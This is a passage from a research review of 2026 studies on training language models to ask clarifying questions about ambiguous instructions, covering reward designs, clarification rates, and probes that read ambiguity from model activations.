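Other 2026 studies trained models through rewards:

- In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), rewarding models for how much information a question gained made their questions useful but infrequent. A bonus tied to the ambiguity labels made them ask more often but less productively. With both, a 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 score of 0.795 on PACIFIC, a set of financial conversations. F1 combines how many of the needed questions a model asks with how many of its questions are needed. The method requires ambiguity labels and a simulated user who cooperates.
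- The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions. Its decisions about whether to ask were right 83.95% of the time across vague and complete instructions.
- *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested dialogues in which a model has to work out what an expression refers to. Without special instructions or training, it asked in 51.9% of the clear cases but only 26.1% of the ambiguous ones. Reinforcement learning didn't always teach it to ask enough. In one run, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes, although many cases needed two or three.

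No one appears to have measured a model's ambiguity signal before and after training it to ask. *FinInteract* (2026) reports that probes can decode ambiguity and its type from four open-weight models' activations on financial questions, but it doesn't compare the activations before and after such training. It notes that the probes still need a word-count control and a steering test.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues come closest to a before-and-after measurement. They tested A²Search, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to handle ambiguous questions, and got an AUROC of 0.707 from its final-layer activations. They didn't test the Qwen2.5 model it started from. They also compared two standard models with versions tuned to give more varied answers. The AUROC was 0.71 for the standard Llama-3.1-8B and 0.726 for the tuned version. For Qwen3-14B, it was 0.718 for the standard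 version and 0.730 for the tuned one. With about 2,000 questions, differences this small could be due to chance.

The fine-tuned Granite model would be a good candidate for the missing measurement. He and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and switching these off recovers the original model. Researchers could run the same probes on the same questions with and without those weights to see whether the training improved the representation or only Granite's use of it.
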